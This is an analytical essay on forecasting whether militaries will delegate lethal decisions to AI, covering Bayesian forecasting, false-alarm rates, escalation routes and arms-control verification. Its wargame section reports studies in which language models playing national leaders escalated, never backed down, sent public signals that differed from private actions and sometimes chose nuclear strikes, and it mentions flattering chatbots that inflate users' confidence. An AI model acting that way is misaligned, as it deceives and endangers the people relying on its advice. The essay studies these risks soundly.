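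Metaculus (2025) provides a rough check. It asked when any G-20 member would first field lethal AI weapons that operate without a human in the loop. Before the 2026 reports from Ukraine, the median answer from 17 forecasters was May 2031. That implies perhaps a 45 percent chance that at least one member would do so by the end of 2030. If only five G-20 countries were realistic candidates, equally likely and independent, each would have about an 11 percent chance. With three candidates, each would have about an 18 percent chance. The question about Country Y is narrower in some ways, because it requires proof and a crewed target, but the 2026 reports are a reason to raise the estimate.

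The reference class must include militaries at peace. If it contained only militaries at war, the prior would already include the effect of war, and the forecaster would count that effect again in the next step.

### Updating the prior

Country Y has been at war for a year. Its air-defence batteries have used automatic modes before, and its published policy requires an officer to approve every attack on people. A likelihood ratio measures how much each fact should change the forecast. It is how often the fact holds among militaries that end up delegating in this way, divided by how often it holds among those that don't.

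Ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. A probability of 20 percent means 0.20 against 0.80, or odds of 0.25. To convert odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. All the shares below are invented:

| Fact about Country Y | Share among militaries that delegate | Share among those that don't | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
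| At war | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Has used automatic modes | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Restrictive policy | 42% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.525 | 34% |

The forecast of 34 percent is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that each fact adds new information. The first two facts overlap, since militaries at war are more likely to have used automatic modes to defend against missiles. Suppose that among militaries already at war, 90 percent of those that delegate have used automatic modes, compared with 75 percent of the others. The second ratio should then be 90/75, or 1.2. The odds become 0.25 × 2 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the forecast drops to about 30 percent.

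None of these facts measures organizational culture directly. Past use of automatic modes comes closest, but the Patriot batteries' change of practice showed that such use can depend heavily on the threat. A forecaster would include a cultural feature in the same way, by assigning it a ratio. If Country Y's pre-war inquiries show that its army punishes missed attacks more harshly than wrongful ones, the ratio might be 1.3, which raises 30 percent to 35. If the army does the opposite, a ratio of 0.8 lowers the 30 percent to 25. Command style would get a ratio of 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged, because the radar and air-defence cases did not consistently support either direction. The evidence about culture must come from something other than the army's use of AI, or the argument would be circular.

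### Where the ratios come from

Ideally, a forecaster would take the ratios from a large set of independently coded past cases, but no such set exists. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, finds that NATO lacks adequate real-world data for forecasting land warfare in general, and there is much less data on delegation to AI.

A dozen cases would not be enough. Imagine that six of 12 militaries delegated a certain decision, and that four of those six were at war, compared with two of the six that did not delegate. The ratio is 2, as in the forecast. If a researcher reclassified one of the two wartime militaries that did not delegate as being at peace, the ratio would rise to 4. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 7, so the data could not rule out that war makes delegation less likely. Replacing 2 with the ends of that interval would give forecasts for Country Y of 11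 and 60 percent.

Militaries influence one another, as they did with radar and precision weapons, so four national cases may provide less information than four independent experiments.

In practice, the ratios are therefore judgements. Forecasters can use theory and history to judge whether a ratio should be above or below 1, and several people can estimate its size separately before comparing answers. When the evidence is weak, the ratio should stay close to 1. The prior deserves at least as much attention, because with the same three ratios, a prior of 10 percent would give a forecast of 16 percent, and a prior of 30 percent would give 42 percent.

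### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). If the answer for Country Y is yes, the 34 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.34)² + (0 − 0.66)² = 0.87. If the answer is no, it scores (0 − 0.34)² + (1 − 0.66)² = 0.23. Some forecasters count only one of the two squared terms, which halves these numbers.

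| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 34% | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 34 percent expects a score of 0.45 from reporting it, and a worse score of 0.56 from reporting 10 percent to look decisive.

One result can't show whether 34 or 30 percent was the better forecast, because 30 percent will score better if the answer is no and worse if it is yes, however good the reasoning behind it. If 34 percent were exactly right, it would take about 2,000 independent questions of this kind to show reliably that 30 percent was worse. Arguing over the exact size of the second ratio is therefore a poor use of time. The score is more useful for catching large errors, such as giving each of 20 militaries a 5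 percent chance of delegating when seven of them do.

Forecasters also need questions that resolve, because they can't learn from a question until someone decides the answer. On Metaculus, 124 forecasters gave *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* a 38 percent probability, but the question closed for predictions and nobody has yet resolved it.

There is good evidence that practice and method improve short-term forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training, including how to use reference classes, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in tournaments sponsored by the U.S. intelligence community. But the forecast for Country Y covers four years, and most of the tournament questions closed within one, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

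### The record of long-range forecasts

Studies of longer forecasts mostly cover technology. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020, drawn from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a U.S. Army project and a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), by the same two researchers for NATO's Defense College, repeats the overall figure.

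The study scored whether a technology was ready, not whether armies used it, so its result is less encouraging for anyone forecasting military AI than it sounds. A statement counted as entirely true if any developed country had a tested system, sold one or had tried one in operations. Kott and Perconti chose not to measure how widely armies fielded each technology, because wide use often depends on whether a war makes it necessary. One statement, taken from the novel, was that a gun would automatically find a target and fire. An expert could correctly mark that as true without knowing whether any army allowed its guns to do so.

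The average may also overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Some forecasts were easy, such as the one that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. The study did not count important technologies that they had failed to predict. It also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became an unconditional prediction.

Other studies show how much the result depends on the scoring. As Open Philanthropy describes, Richard Albright had eight experts assess 100 predictions for the year 2000 from a well-known 1967 book. About 80 percent of those on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti summarize, Fye and colleagues found that about 38 percent of technology forecasts looking ten years ahead or less succeeded, but only 14 percent of those looking 11 or more years ahead. They counted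 a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year, within 30 percent of the forecast's length, whereas the military study accepted any date up to 2020.

These results support fairly confident forecasts that Country Y's army will be able to buy drones that can attack vehicles on their own. But they are almost no help in forecasting whether its generals will permit such attacks, which the question mostly depends on.

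### Indicators to watch

After publishing the forecast, a forecaster can watch for evidence that separates armies likely to delegate from the rest. It helps to write down in advance what would count.

| Indicator | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise rules | Drones may attack vehicles in a marked area without approval | Every attack needs approval, even when the enemy jams the link | Umpires may simplify rules to save time |
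| Training hours | Crews spend more time setting areas and time limits for attacks | Crews spend more time spotting and rejecting false targets | Published totals rarely show what crews practised |
| Approval rates | Staff approve almost everything within seconds | Staff regularly reject recommendations and record why | An accurate system deserves a high approval rate |
| Contract terms | The army asks for attacks that work with no data link | The software cannot fire until someone confirms the target | Many experimental contracts never reach units |
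| Treatment of officers who override a system | The army reprimands officers for delays, even when they were right to check | The army promotes officers who stopped a bad attack | One publicized case may be unusual |

Approval rates are the most direct evidence of actual reliance on AI, but they are among the hardest to obtain. Targeting speed is sometimes easier to find out but, as with Maven, a forecaster can learn little from it without also knowing how many people were checking.

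Suppose that in 2027 Country Y's army issues an exercise order that lets its drones attack vehicles without approval. If half of the armies that go on to delegate issue such an order beforehand, and only a fifth of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 2.5. The odds rise from 0.42 to 1.05, and the forecast rises from 30 to 51 percent. If the army then adds training hours for the same kind of attack, the forecast should rise much less, because both changes probably come from the same decision.

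The forecast should also fall as time passes without news of such an attack. If the 30 percent chance is spread evenly over the four years, it is a little over 8 percent a year. After two years with no proof of an attack, the forecast should be down to about 16 percent, provided nothing else has changed and investigators still have access to the battlefield.

### How forecasts go wrong

A national stereotype can enter the calculation several times without the forecaster noticing. Someone who thinks of Country Y's soldiers as obedient might choose a high prior, then read the automatic air-defence modes as a sign of obedience, and then dismiss the restrictive policy because obedient people will do whatever a general says. Forecasters can also misjudge a country they have studied closely. Pyke (2017) describes how American authorities treated Japan as a primary rival after 1918 and focused most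 of their intelligence gathering on it, but still failed to appreciate the threat from its air power in 1941. He cautions against simple explanations of that failure.

Mirror-imaging is the opposite mistake, assuming that another military thinks like one's own. Mahnken (2002) found that American intelligence between the world wars was better at spotting foreign innovations in areas the United States was also testing, and tended to watch established weapons and methods already proven in combat. A forecaster from a country with plenty of drone pilots might likewise miss how attractive unsupervised attacks look to an army running out of pilots. The remedy is to start from Country Y's problems, such as losses, a pilot shortage and jamming.

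Official documents can mislead forecasters in either direction. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, trace the failed predictions of 2022 partly to misplaced faith in Russia's military modernization, and find the experts' certainty as remarkable as their error. But *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022) warns against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian military power from one badly planned invasion.

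Ukraine's written policy on AI differs from its practice in the same way. Small Wars Journal describes an official ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack, but Ukrainian drones now routinely use it at that stage. The defence ministry also prohibits fully autonomous operation, yet Meduza reports that former defence minister Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently. This is why the restrictive policy in the worked forecast gets a ratio of only 0.7. A strict policy may also make an army less willing to admit what it does, which would lower the chance of proving that it uses AI this way more than the chance that it does so.

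Rapid progress in AI mainly risks making the prior outdated. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry 2026) notes that Russia can get them through resale markets, although the manufacturer does not sell them there. If 15 militaries can carry out autonomous drone attacks in 2026, 40 might be able to by 2029, and with better software. A software update can also make a drone autonomous within days, after analysts have already classified it as remotely piloted. A forecaster should therefore rebuild the reference class every six months or so, because new likelihood ratios cannot correct a prior based on what drones could do in 2026.

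## What differences in delegation mean for escalation

Suppose Country Y's army starts letting drones attack vehicles without approval. Its neighbours would want to know whether this makes war more likely, or a small clash harder to stop. Escalation is inadvertent when people make a conflict more severe without intending or expecting to. Delegation to AI could cause this in four ways. A military might accept a false warning, or its weapons might respond before anyone can reconsider. A rival might wrongly believe that someone ordered an attack. Or a leader might take a risk because a machine's advice sounded certain.

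### Accepting a false warning

When attacks are rare, even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Imagine a system that looks for an attack once in every period. A real attack comes in one period out of 10,000. The system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the periods without one. This is what happens over a million periods:

| | Real attack | No attack |
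|---|---|---|
| Periods | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 percent, are real. An officer who knows only that the system detects 99 percent of attacks could easily think an alarm is 99 percent likely to be real.

Now suppose two militaries buy this system. Reviewers in the first pass 5 of every 100 false alarms to their commanders, and reviewers in the second pass 40. If each period is a day, the first military's commanders receive a false warning about once every five and a half years, and the second's about once every eight months. Most of the warnings that reach commanders are false even in the first military. If reviewers never reject a real alarm, about one in six of the warnings they pass on is real in the first military, and about one in 40 in the second.

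The gap between West Point cadets and civilians suggests that groups can differ this much with the same machine. How a military treats error and how much its reviewers practice with false alarms should both affect how many alarms they pass on. Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person looks at different evidence. Two independent reviewers who each reject 60 percent of false alarms would together pass on 16 in 100, while two who read the same screen might still pass on nearly 40.

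### Petrov and the Chinese ship

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. According to Horowitz, Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors, but Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that he chose not to alert them. Petrov later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war.

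Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a more recent near miss for CNN. It happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN's account, as Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes it, runs as follows:

1. A Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
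2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

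The longer extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) adds that officials discovered this only just before the planned boarding. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but a boarding could also have ended in a diplomatic protest. The incident is better evidence that a false AI-assisted report can set off a military operation than that the two countries nearly fought.

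On the delegation grid, this chatbot only provided information. It didn't control a weapon or recommend boarding the ship, so rules on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. Petrov knew that a computer had produced his alarm and questioned it at once, but the officials handling the ship report seem to have learned about the chatbot only when they checked, after aircraft had taken off. The second use of AI may have made that check less likely, because it put a doubtful conclusion in the format of an ordinary intelligence report.

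An analyst could have made the same mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. CNN found that American military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. If a military required analysts to mark AI-generated claims and attach the original evidence, its commanders would be more likely to catch errors early.

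### Responses too fast to reconsider

Suppose two navies' drones patrol the same strait, and each drone shoots back within two seconds of coming under fire. An officer needs a minute to understand what is happening. By then the drones could have exchanged 30 shots, and the officers would be deciding how to respond to a battle rather than to a single mistaken shot.

Financial markets have already had an accident of this kind. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which erased hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. Exchanges could cancel some of the trades afterwards, which isn't possible once a navy has sunk a ship. Erskine and Miller raise a similar concern about cyber defence, where an automated response to an attack could in effect start an armed conflict.

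Speed can also cause escalation indirectly. Horowitz describes a fear that AI will let an enemy win a conventional war before leaders have time to think about their nuclear weapons. Leaders might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land, or give lower commanders advance authority to launch. But he points out that nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war quickly, so faster warfare need not change their plans much.

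The limits a military programs in advance matter most for this route. A drone that must stop after one shot and wait for instructions can start a clash but can't sustain it. Command style could help or hurt. Under mission command, the officer nearest the drones could switch them off without asking permission. Under detailed command, that officer might have to wait for headquarters, but headquarters could order every unit to stop at once.

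### Misreading whether anyone ordered the attack

A government that loses an aircraft has to decide whether the other side meant to shoot it down. Horowitz notes that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that it is hard to convince anyone that a software accident was an accident. A government that attacked on purpose would also have reason to blame the software.

Militaries that delegate differently are more likely to misjudge whether an attack was deliberate if each assumes that the other works as it does. Suppose Country A requires an officer to approve each shot, and 90 percent of its shots hit what its commanders wanted to attack. Country B lets its batteries fire automatically, and only 50 percent of its shots do. When B shoots down one of A's aircraft, A's leaders judge B by their own experience and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 90 percent. If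 they would retaliate only above 70 percent, they retaliate because they are mistaken about B's procedures.

Command style should influence these judgements even if it has little effect on delegation. Outsiders who think a military does nothing without orders from the top will tend to see its accidents as deliberate. A military known for giving junior officers more freedom can more plausibly say that one of them made a mistake. A record of publishing honest investigations should also help, although early statements can be wrong, as the first American statement about the Iranian airliner was.

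### Encounters between unlike militaries

How fast a clash unfolds and how likely the two sides are to misread each other depend on which militaries are involved. The table applies the reasoning above to two navies whose ships or drones meet at sea.

| Encounter | Pace | Most likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Both require approval for each shot | Minutes between shots | Taking a junior officer's mistake for government policy |
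| One requires approval, the other fires automatically | The slower navy's decisions limit the pace | The slower navy takes a software error for an order; the faster one takes a deliberate attack for an error |
| Both fire automatically | Seconds between shots | Both know software may have erred but have no time to find out |

An encounter between two militaries that both let software decide when to fire can be more dangerous than one in which only one side does. If the automatic system fires only when fired upon, a navy that pauses for a minute before each shot slows the whole exchange, and that delay disappears when both navies rely on software.

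However, the slower navy may switch to automatic fire at the start of the next crisis if its officers expect to lose ships while they wait for approval. Two navies that usually delegate differently may then both rely on automatic fire when the risk is highest. A forecast that Country X's navy will keep officers in control should therefore depend partly on what its main rival does.

The risk of escalation also depends on which decisions a military delegates. Chinese and American ships probably both let computers fire at incoming missiles, and destroying a missile kills nobody. The danger is that the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot battery did in 2003, or that a navy also lets it fire at crewed ships.

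### Leaders emboldened by confident advice

In the fourth route, a leader attacks deliberately but expects an easier war than the one that follows. Horowitz cites research showing that overconfidence makes war and miscalculation more likely. He worries, for example, that a government might take more chances in a crisis because it believes AI surveillance gives it an advantage.

Chatbots may encourage this kind of confidence. Defense One (2026) reports that research from the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that flattering chatbots give people a false sense of confidence. Neither finding comes from presidents or generals, who have staff to challenge them and much more at stake. Erskine and Miller add that a leader who thinks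 of the system as an agent that can bear responsibility may feel less responsible for starting a war.

Advice can also look better supported than it is if several agencies use the same model. A leader who hears three matching assessments may not know that all three repeat the same error.

This risk should be highest where officers fear delivering bad news and nobody outside the leader's circle can question the analysis. China fits that description, given its purges and false readiness reports, although its military newspaper has warned about AI that flatters. The risk should be lower where rival agencies keep their own sources and officers can disagree with a leader without losing their jobs. American officers formally have more of that freedom, but the culture of reporting success that Steckler describes could weaken it.

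### Wargames and simulated crises

Researchers have used simulations to study these routes to escalation because real crises are rare and secret. RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* used a wargame in which people played countries whose forces relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems. The players changed their systems' autonomous settings to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. This supports the idea that navies will change their settings during a crisis. But a single exploratory game can only show how escalation might happen, not how often it would.

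More recent simulations test language models. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight fictional countries, and found that all five escalated in some form and did so unpredictably. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

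Payne's own study pitted three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns. Each turn had three steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

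The simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told that the change was unintentional. The opponent therefore faced the same problem as a government that has just lost an aircraft and must decide whether the other side intended it.

No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Time limits made a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne writes that one model seemed passive until a deadline meant defeat, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons.

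We can't estimate from these results how likely a government using AI is to start a nuclear war. The models played both leaders, so no president or general could reject their advice. Every game had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to compete, and Payne gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leadership style. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

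For comparing militaries, the differences between models and between scenarios matter more than the overall level of aggression. Two general staffs could receive opposite advice because they bought different models, or because one mentioned a deadline in its question. Asking several models, and rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changes, would protect staff better than accepting the first reply. Whether staff do this depends partly on organizational habit.

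### Confidence in nuclear retaliation

Horowitz thinks nuclear stability depends most on a state's confidence in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. His prediction about North Korea and Pakistan is based on the same factor. A state that is sure its submarines or mobile missiles would survive can wait and check a warning, while a less confident one may feel it has to act at once.

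AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy find the weapons. Drones might follow mobile launchers on land, and sensors in narrow sea passages might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts this would make a disarming attack easy, because the attacker would have to find every launcher at the same moment and hit it before it moved. If the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the attacks were independent, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. But either side might still overestimate the attacker's chances.

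Russia is a difficult case for the theory. It has a large nuclear arsenal, yet it inherited Perimeter and has announced Poseidon, a long-range underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies on nuclear weapons more and earlier because it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces. The American choice is also hard to interpret. In 2016 the general in charge of the U.S. Air Force's bombers wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, saying "I like the man in the loop". His preference may have come from pilot culture, or the United States may have been secure enough not to need an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

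To separate these explanations without circular reasoning, a forecaster would have to measure second-strike confidence independently of automation, for instance by checking how many submarines a country keeps at sea and how widely it disperses its missiles. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so even good measurements might not show which explanation is right. Still, second-strike confidence gives a clearer prediction than command style does, and it explains why the same military might automate more after its rival deploys better sensors.

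### Automated nuclear threats

A government might also automate its nuclear forces to frighten an opponent. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. A leader who has handed the decision to a machine can try to make such a threat more believable by claiming to be unable to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 members of the British Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the British public. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while the rest read that people controlled the launch.

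Automating the threat made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out. It made parliamentarians 9 points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer.

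The result for parliamentarians is uncertain. If each group had about 50 members who answered yes or no, the margin of error on the difference would be up to about 20 percentage points. Participants were also told that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of this. That would be hard because the government could not safely share the source code and would have an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think that autocratic regimes known to distrust their militaries might be more convincing. If so, the distrust that the substitution argument relies on could make automation more useful to rulers in dealing with foreign enemies as well as at home.

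An automated threat combines two of the earlier dangers, because a false report that NATO had intervened could lead to a launch before anyone could correct it. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to avoid such a system for this reason. They think governments are most tempted to use one when they fear losing their leadership in a first strike or are already losing a conventional war.

### How AI can reduce error

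AI could also prevent some of these mistakes. Horowitz points out that tired, angry and poorly trained people already make fatal errors. Faster detection of a missile launch might give a leader more time to think. He also argues that militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have good reasons to test AI carefully before relying on it to warn of a nuclear attack.

A technical improvement can outweigh a large difference between two militaries' habits. In the false-alarm example, suppose new software cuts the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Over 10,000 periods, it would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 100. The less careful reviewers, who reject 60 percent, would pass about 4 of them, fewer than the 5 that the careful reviewers passed with the old software.

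However, reviewers may stop checking once false alarms become rare. If they passed everything, commanders would receive 10 false warnings, twice as many as the careful reviewers passed before the improvement. Laboratory research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Horowitz cites, supports this concern. People who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when other, completely reliable indicators contradicted it.

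Distrust can cause accidents too. If officers ignore a program that correctly identifies an alarm as false, they lose the protection it offers.

Software can also check other software. According to Keating, Palantir changed Maven after the Minab school strike so that it would re-examine the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. A similar check might have caught the error about the Chinese ship before the report circulated, if it had examined the original evidence about the cargo rather than just the chatbot's summary.

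## What differences in delegation mean for arms control

A treaty could reduce some of these dangers, for instance by forbidding ships to fire at crewed aircraft without a person's approval. But two militaries can obey the same rule and still rely on AI to very different degrees.

If the rule is that a person must decide on every attack, one military may comply by telling a duty officer to press a button, which doesn't change how much it actually relies on AI. Another may change its reliance by training officers with false targets and letting them refuse an attack without calling headquarters.

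Organizational culture is likely to matter most when a rule requires "human control" without specifying how to exercise it, because officers then decide what that means in an operations room.

### Four kinds of measure

The table compares four kinds of limit. The column on resistance is a forecast based on the earlier evidence, not a record of what each military has said.

| Measure | What outsiders can verify | Who would resist most | How to evade it |
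|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on defined weapons | Some hardware; rarely what the software does | Militaries short of operators or facing heavy jamming | Define the weapon narrowly, or add autonomy later by software update |
| Required human decision | Records of approvals, if the military shares them | Crews defending against missiles; headquarters that want many targets a day | Approve everything without looking |
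| Limits on place, time or target | Where and when a weapon struck, and what it hit | Armies hunting moving targets far behind the front | Set huge areas and long periods, or blame a malfunction |
| Confidence-building (notifications, hotlines) | Whether a notice arrived or someone answered | Secretive militaries, and those whose officers need permission to talk | Send vague notices, or don't pick up |

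A ban on drones that attack without human approval is hard to verify because they can have the same airframe, camera and computer as drones that require it. Even if inspectors saw that a drone required approval, its owner could change the setting after they left. A ban on weapons with no means of contacting an operator would be easier to check, since wreckage can show that a weapon had no antenna, as it did in Zaporizhzhia.

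Limits on place and time also leave physical evidence, but their effect depends on how large an area and how long a period they allow. Two armies could truthfully say that they limit their drones, even if their limits differ greatly. Suppose one army's drone may attack vehicles within a 5-by-5-kilometre square for half an hour, which covers 12.5 square-kilometre-hours. The other's may do so within a 50-by-50-kilometre square for a day, which covers 60,000, or 4,800 times as much. If civilian vehicles are equally common in both areas, the second drone has 4,800 times as many chances to mistake one for a target.

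Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, help a government find out whether an attack was an accident, without restricting weapons. They are therefore most useful when rivals misread each other's procedures. A hotline works only if the other side answers, however. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That was probably a political decision, but a hotline could also be too slow for a clash between drones if officers need party approval to speak to foreigners.

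### Proving that a person decided

Human control is harder to inspect than a missile because it is something people do, often in secret and in seconds. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, what the operator decided and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the record.
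3. The military keeps the record secret but sends the hash to an international inspectorate.
4. After a suspicious attack, inspectors ask for the record and recalculate its hash. If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since the military sent the hash.

Inspectors could also request records at random. If 5 percent of attacks lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such attack about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works only if every attack is recorded. An army that switched off recording for its unsupervised drones would pass inspection unless investigators found the wreckage.

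A genuine record also can't prove that the operator was paying attention. It can show, though, that someone approved 30 attacks in two minutes, which would be good evidence that nobody checked them. Militaries have strong reason to refuse even this much access, because the records would reveal what their sensors can see.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its expert group has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria and five other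 countries proposed opening negotiations. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that 128 countries have ratified the convention, which works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Even if each country independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be about 28 percent. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the resulting rules could be binding or optional, and that negotiators considered the compromise better than nothing.

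*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. Delegates began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the meetings were closed. He blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but in his account of the final hours only Russia refuses the wording.

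The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so one country can't block a resolution, but its resolutions aren't binding. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support in autumn 2026.

The United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, promising among other things to train personnel to understand a system's limits and reduce automation bias. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* that the declaration also calls for military AI that a country's own defence personnel can audit. That would help a military check itself, but it gives foreign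 inspectors no access.

The second effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Grantland and colleagues report that only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit signed its declaration.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no means of verification. It covered only the decision itself, not the software that warns a leader of an attack.

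In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed on a broader principle, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Under Bessent's wording, a general who ordered a campaign could satisfy the principle even if software chose every target, and a two-second exchange of fire between patrol drones might not count as a major operation.

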